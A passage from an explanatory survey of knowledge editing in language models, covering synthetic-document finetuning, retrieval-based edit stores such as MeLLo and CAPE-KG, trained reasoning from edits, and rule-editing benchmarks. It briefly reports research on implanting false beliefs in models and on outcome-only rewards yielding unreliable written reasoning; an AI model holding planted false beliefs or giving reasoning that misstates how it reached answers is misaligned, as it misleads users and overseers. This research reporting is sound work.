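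Narrow fine-tuning can also shift a model's behaviour well beyond the training subject in less obvious ways. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on liberal or conservative conversations. Its abstract reports that the political shift faded on questions further from the training topics but still influenced a separate task measuring gender bias. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training on false facts made true and false statements in general harder to separate with a linear probe. The ethical advice that improved Claude's conduct is a beneficial example of the same spread. The usual locality tests, which check neighbouring facts, would miss most of these effects.

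SDF is also far more expensive than a localised edit, which takes seconds. Writing 40,000 documents cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with the cheaper GPT-4.1 Nano, not including training. Fewer documents are often enough, since belief typically appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000. For plausible claims, repeating 2,000 documents many times worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones, but for the false rule about code comments, it lowered the rate of belief from 80% to 50%.

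*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its method trains a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, each with the fact stated in the prompt, while ordinary SDF uses 10,000. This produced stronger beliefs than prompting a model without this training, but they didn't hold up as well as beliefs from ordinary SDF when someone argued against them over several turns.

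## Methods that keep the change outside the weights

Putting a new fact or rule in the prompt generally worked better than ROME on RippleEdits and RuleEdit-200, and slightly better on TAXI. But a prompt can't hold every edit a system will need, so the system has to choose which ones to include. The methods below store edits outside the model, as sentences or as a graph, and look up the relevant ones for each question. Some also train the model, but only to reason from the edits it receives.

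### How MeLLo answers a question

The 2023 paper *MQuAKE* introduced a benchmark and one such method, MeLLo. MeLLo stores each edit as a sentence, and a separate retrieval model turns the sentences into vectors. For each question, the retrieval model returns the sentence whose vector is closest to the question's, even if no stored edit is relevant.

Suppose the store contains an edit that makes Jared Kushner a Canadian, and someone asks for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen. MeLLo then works as follows:

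1. The model writes a first sub-question, who Ivanka Trump's spouse is, and answers "Jared Kushner" from its weights.
2. The closest stored edit is about David Cameron's marriage. The model finds no contradiction and keeps its answer.
3. The model asks which country Kushner is a citizen of and answers "United States". The closest edit gives Canada, which contradicts this, so the model changes its answer to "Canada".
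4. The model asks for the capital of Canada and answers "Ottawa". The closest edit makes Seattle the capital of the United States. That doesn't contradict "Ottawa", which becomes the final answer.

Nobody had to work out in advance that the edit to Kushner's citizenship would lead to the answer "Ottawa". The model also writes down each intermediate answer, so it doesn't have to chain the facts in a single pass through its layers.

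The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MQuAKE's invented edits. The column headings give the number of test cases whose edits are in the model or the store at the same time.

| | 1 case | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 11.8 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-J, MeLLo | 38.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3.5, MeLLo | 52.1 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 30.9 |
| GPT-3.5, all the needed edits found | 88.1 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 |

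MeLLo did much better than MEMIT, but its accuracy fell as the store grew, partly because the retrieval model found the right edits less often. With one case in the store, MeLLo found all the needed edits 88.1% of the time but answered only 52.1% of the cases correctly, so retrieval wasn't the only problem.

Both models are now far behind the best, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. MeLLo's lasting influence is its loop, which splits a question, answers each part and checks the answer against the store. Later designs try to fix the points where that loop fails.

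### Questions that don't split, or split badly

Some questions can't be split into simpler ones. Suppose an edit changes Tom's employer from Amazon to Twitter, and someone asks who Tom's boss is. The stored edit doesn't name his boss, so the model may still answer "Jeff Bezos". *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Ali and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with RULE-KE, which derives further edits before any question is asked. It mines rules from Wikidata, such as "if someone works for a company, the company's owner is their boss". When an edit matches part of a rule, RULE-KE fills in the rest from other edits or by querying a language model. It then stores the conclusion, in this case that Tom's boss is Elon Musk, as another edit.

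RULE-KE works much like ChainEdit, except that it keeps its edits in a text store instead of the weights. It too can add false edits when a rule is doubtful. For example, a rule that a company's owner is its employees' boss fails for Twitter, where most employees would have named someone else. The extra edits also make the store about 3.9 times as large, so the right one is harder to find. RULE-KE slightly lowered accuracy on questions that involved no edit.

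A model can also split a question into the right parts but put them in the wrong order. To find the country of citizenship of the author of *Harry Potter*, it has to look up the author first. If it starts with citizenship, it will look for the citizenship of a book. Simon and Ewetz designed CHECK (2025) to catch such mistakes the way a compiler catches a program that passes text to a function that takes a number. They labelled the input and output of each relation by hand as a person, place or thing. "Author" takes a thing and returns a person, while "citizenship" takes a person and returns a place. If one step's output type doesn't match the next step's input type, CHECK looks for the smallest reordering that makes the types match. If there is none, it has the model split the question again with more randomness.

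The check can't detect an error when the types match. "The mother of Alice's husband" and "the husband of Alice's mother" both go from person to person to person, but they refer to different people. Labelling by hand is also practical only because MQuAKE uses so few relations.

### Edits that contradict each other

Graph stores replace the list of sentences with a network of people, places and things joined by relations. KeDKG, an earlier design, puts all the edits into one graph. This causes trouble on MQuAKE, where one case may change K-pop's country of origin to Turkey and another may change it to Germany, because the graph can keep only one of these edits.

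*Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Deng, Han and colleagues, 2025) solves this by separating the cases. Its system, CAPE-KG, has a base graph of unedited facts and a separate layer for each case's edits. If a sub-question's subject or relation appears in the current case's edits, CAPE-KG searches that case's layer; otherwise it searches the base graph. If it finds no good match for a question that an edit affects, it puts the edit into the prompt so that the model doesn't answer from memory alone.

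This routing matters more than the separate layers. With GPT-3.5, removing the new retrieval procedure lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 53.3%, while removing the layered graph lowered it only to 75.0%.

### Errors that build up along a chain

In all these designs, one wrong step usually makes the later steps wrong too. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get a four-step chain right only about 66% of the time, if the errors are independent.

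Guo, Sun and colleagues, in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, give an example in which a model is asked the nationality of the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The model answers "Mozart" to the first sub-question, and the store returns an edit about the author of *The Little Prince*. The model wrongly treats this edit as contradicting its answer, adopts Saint-Exupéry as the author, and gives "France" as the final answer.

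Their method, Tree of Editing (AAAI 2026), generates three possible sub-questions from each surviving path at each step, scores them, and continues with the best two overall. It takes the final answer from the path with the highest average score, so one bad sub-question won't necessarily make the answer wrong.

Tree of Editing also stops the model from judging its own answers, because language models tend to favour information that agrees with what they learned in training. A small separate classifier compares each answer with the retrieved edit and keeps the model's answer only if the two seem unrelated. The classifier accounts for much of the improvement. When Llama 3 8B made the comparison itself, its judgements were 78.5% accurate, down from 92.0% with the classifier, and accuracy on MQuAKE fell from 53.1% to 38.1%.

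The next table compares these designs with MeLLo on MQuAKE. Each row uses one model and one set of questions, but test conditions differ between papers, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

| New design | Model | MeLLo, % correct | New design, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULE-KE added to MeLLo, 1 case stored | Llama-2 7B | 36.1 | 51.3 |
| RULE-KE added to MeLLo, all cases stored | Llama-2 7B | 21.3 | 26.1 |
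| CHECK | GPT-J | 15.0 | 42.3 |
| CAPE-KG, 1 case stored | Llama-2 7B | 33.6 | 78.0 |
| CAPE-KG, all cases stored | Llama-2 7B | 17.3 | 78.4 |
| Tree of Editing | Llama 3 8B | 30.4 | 53.1 |

CAPE-KG's accuracy doesn't fall as the store grows, because each question searches only the edits from its own case. Deng and colleagues defend this by pointing out that different users may need edits that don't affect one another. But the system then has to identify which set of edits applies to each question. A general rule also needs the opposite arrangement, since "no bird can fly" should affect every question about birds.

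RULE-KE helped more on a benchmark that Cheng and colleagues built around 17 logical rules, where it raised MeLLo's accuracy on Llama-2 7B from 18.2% to 41.2% with one case stored. The 112.9% gain in the paper's abstract is the relative increase from the best score without the rules (19.8%) to the best score with them (42.2%).

Better models narrow some of these gaps. With GPT-4o, Tree of Editing scored 60.8%, RAE (another retrieval method) 58.7%, and MeLLo 45.3%. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, RAE scored slightly higher than Tree of Editing.

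### Showing a model how to use an edit

A model may have the right edit in its prompt and still fail to use it correctly. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds five worked examples to the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer. In one example, the new fact is that the actress Ellie Kemper is a citizen of Croatia, and the reasoning goes from Kemper to Croatia to Croatia's head of state.

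On MQuAKE with Vicuna-7B, the examples raised accuracy to 87.3%, compared with 20.6% for the new fact alone. Adding the general instruction "Think step by step" to the question instead gave 20.0%.

However, the examples came from MQuAKE itself, and the system chose those most similar to the test question, so they may have included the relations needed to answer it. On edits to popular subjects in RippleEdits, RippleCoT scored 47.5% with GPT-J, slightly below MEMIT's 50.2%, but it reached 89.8% with Vicuna-7B.

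### Training a model to reason from edits

Developers can train the model once to work from supplied edits, instead of adding examples to every prompt. *Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems that such training has to overcome.

A model can take a shortcut, skipping the new information and answering from an association it learned in training. In one illustration, Alan Moore appears in the updated information, but the model falls back on the familiar link between Stan Lee and Iron Man.

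The other problem is distractors, which are irrelevant edits that end up in the prompt. Any real retrieval system will supply some. On four-step MQuAKE questions with Qwen2.5-7B, adding four distractors cut the accuracy of an earlier method, EditCoT, from 67.5% to 30.1%. The accuracy of Reason-KE++ fell much less, from 98.8% to 88.0%.

Reason-KE++ first trains the model to imitate 718 examples in which it restates the relevant edit, splits the question and answers each part. It then uses reinforcement learning with the reward

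R = αR(process) + (1 − α)R(outcome)

The outcome score measures whether the final answer is right. The process score measures whether the model wrote the right number of sub-questions, whether they resemble the reference sub-questions, and whether it answered them correctly. The weight α sets the balance between the two scores. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 whatever it contains.

The table shows what happened when Wu and colleagues added parts of the reward, averaged over tests with and without distractors.

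| Reward | Final answer correct, % | Right number of steps, % | Intermediate answers correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 81.9 | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Final answer | 94.7 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| Final answer and format | 95.6 | 39.8 | 29.7 |
| Full reward | 95.5 | 94.9 | 87.2 |

The paper calls rewarding only the final answer a "deceptive trap" that makes the model's reasoning collapse. But only 21.1% of answers had the right number of steps before any reward, so there was little left to collapse. Rewarding the steps made almost no difference to the final answers, but it lets a person follow the written reasoning and see where an edit came in. Some of the low step scores may come from layout, since a model that correctly combined two steps into one would lose marks.

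Without distractors, Reason-KE++ answered about 98.4% of the 3,000 test cases correctly. In 1,852 of those cases, the final answer appears in one of the supplied edits, so a model could get them right by copying. Reason-KE++ got 99.6% of these right, which implies about 96.5% on the rest, so copying doesn't explain its high score. However, its training questions came from other parts of MQuAKE, so it had practice with the same relations.

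*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, by Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), extends the training to edits written as ordinary prose, such as news reports. They argue that earlier trained methods relied too much on imitation and overfitted to the kinds of edits they had seen. Their method, CoT2Edit, first trains the model to imitate reasoning that other language models wrote for about 3,000 cases. It then uses reinforcement learning on a larger set, including about 10,000 generated examples. When a question comes in, CoT2Edit retrieves the most similar stored edit, and the model reasons from it.

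Fu and colleagues report that CoT2Edit reached 92% accuracy on edits in prose, about 20 percentage points above in-context editing. With 20,000 to 30,000 facts in the store, it answered 89% of reworded questions correctly. Its reward covers the final answer and the format but not the intermediate steps. The Reason-KE++ experiment found that this kind of reward produced good answers with unreliable steps, so CoT2Edit's written reasoning may be a poor guide to how it reached an answer.

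### Does an outside store solve rule edits?

If "no bird can fly" is in the prompt, a model can apply it to a sparrow, an emu or a newly discovered species, so nobody has to list the instances. This is a large advantage over methods that write each consequence into the weights.

The system still has to find the rule. "How does a sparrow escape from a cat?" mentions neither birds in general nor flight, so a search by similarity would probably return an edit about sparrows or cats. Splitting the question into steps doesn't help, because the question seems to have only one. RULE-KE could store "sparrows can't fly" in advance, but that means listing instances again. A developer could put the rule into every prompt, which is reasonable for a few rules but harder with hundreds.

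In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens with many rules. Their benchmark, RuleWorld, has 4.94 million invented rules, such as "if X is happy, then X will go to the forest". Under another rule, anything that enters a forest catches fire, so a question about a happy person may require both rules. Because the rules are arbitrary, a model can't answer from what it learned in training.

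Ordinary search did badly because a rule about "X" shares few words with a question about a particular person. With 1,000 rules in plain language, the best search method found 44% of the needed rules when it could return only as many as the question required. With 10,000 rules, it found 37%.

The table shows the results when Yu and colleagues supplied 1,000 rules with each question. The first three models had all the rules in the prompt.

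| % correct, rules in plain language | One rule | Several separate rules | A chain of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100.0 | 76.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 46.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 64.3 |
| DynaRule | 98.0 | 97.2 | 72.0 |

Chains of rules were hard for every model. The marking requires an exact match, so it may have counted some correct answers as wrong. But that alone is unlikely to explain why the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 fell so much between one rule and a chain. Newer models may do better.

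Finding the relevant rules among the irrelevant ones was the bigger difficulty. But even when the researchers gave GPT-5.1 and two other models only the rules they needed, the models answered just 74% to 90% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and on whether the rules were in plain language or logical notation.

DynaRule, the paper's own method, uses a model with only 7 billion weights. It converts each rule into a pair of vectors that the model's attention can use directly. Before each new step of reasoning, the model produces a special search token that makes it select a new set of rules. This helps because the rule about forests becomes relevant only after the model has worked out that the happy person goes there.

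DynaRule was trained on this kind of question, unlike the models it beat. Its average accuracy fell to 57.0% with 10,000 rules, and to 50.2% when those rules were new to it. On chains of three steps with 10,000 rules, it got only 16% right, because a mistake in an early step leads it to look for the wrong rule in the next.

RuleWorld's rules never conflict. A store that contained both "no bird can fly" and an exception for penguins would need a way to retrieve the exception whenever it retrieved the rule, and a way to determine which one applies.

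### The old belief stays in the weights

Even when an outside store gives the right answer, the model still contains the old fact or rule. The shortcut problem in *Reason-KE++* and the biased comparisons in Tree of Editing suggest that this old knowledge interferes with the new. The experiments on false claims also suggest this, since models that had a claim only in their prompt often abandoned it when someone argued against it.

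One example that Wu and colleagues give of trained knowledge overriding an edit is weaker evidence than it seems. The edit makes NASA the manufacturer of the Volkswagen Caddy, and the question asks where the manufacturer has its headquarters. The earlier Reason-KE model answered "Houston" instead of "Washington, D.C." It had applied the edit correctly but got the location of NASA's headquarters wrong, a fact the edit had not changed.

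Whether the old belief matters depends on the purpose of the edit. If a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of how to make ricin, a store of corrections is little protection once the weights are public, because anyone can run the model without the store. A store also doesn't help with tasks where the model never looks anything up. A model might write software for an aviary that still treats the birds as able to fly, because no question about flight comes up.

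When a country gets a new prime minister or changes its penalty for drink-driving, keeping the old fact in the weights is usually harmless and sometimes useful. A lawyer may need the previous penalty for an offence committed before the law changed. The store's owner can also inspect, correct or delete an edit, and thousands of stored edits don't damage the model's other abilities, whereas thousands of changes to its weights can. Editing the weights also doesn't guarantee that the old fact is gone, since ROME often leaves the old answer among the most probable ones.
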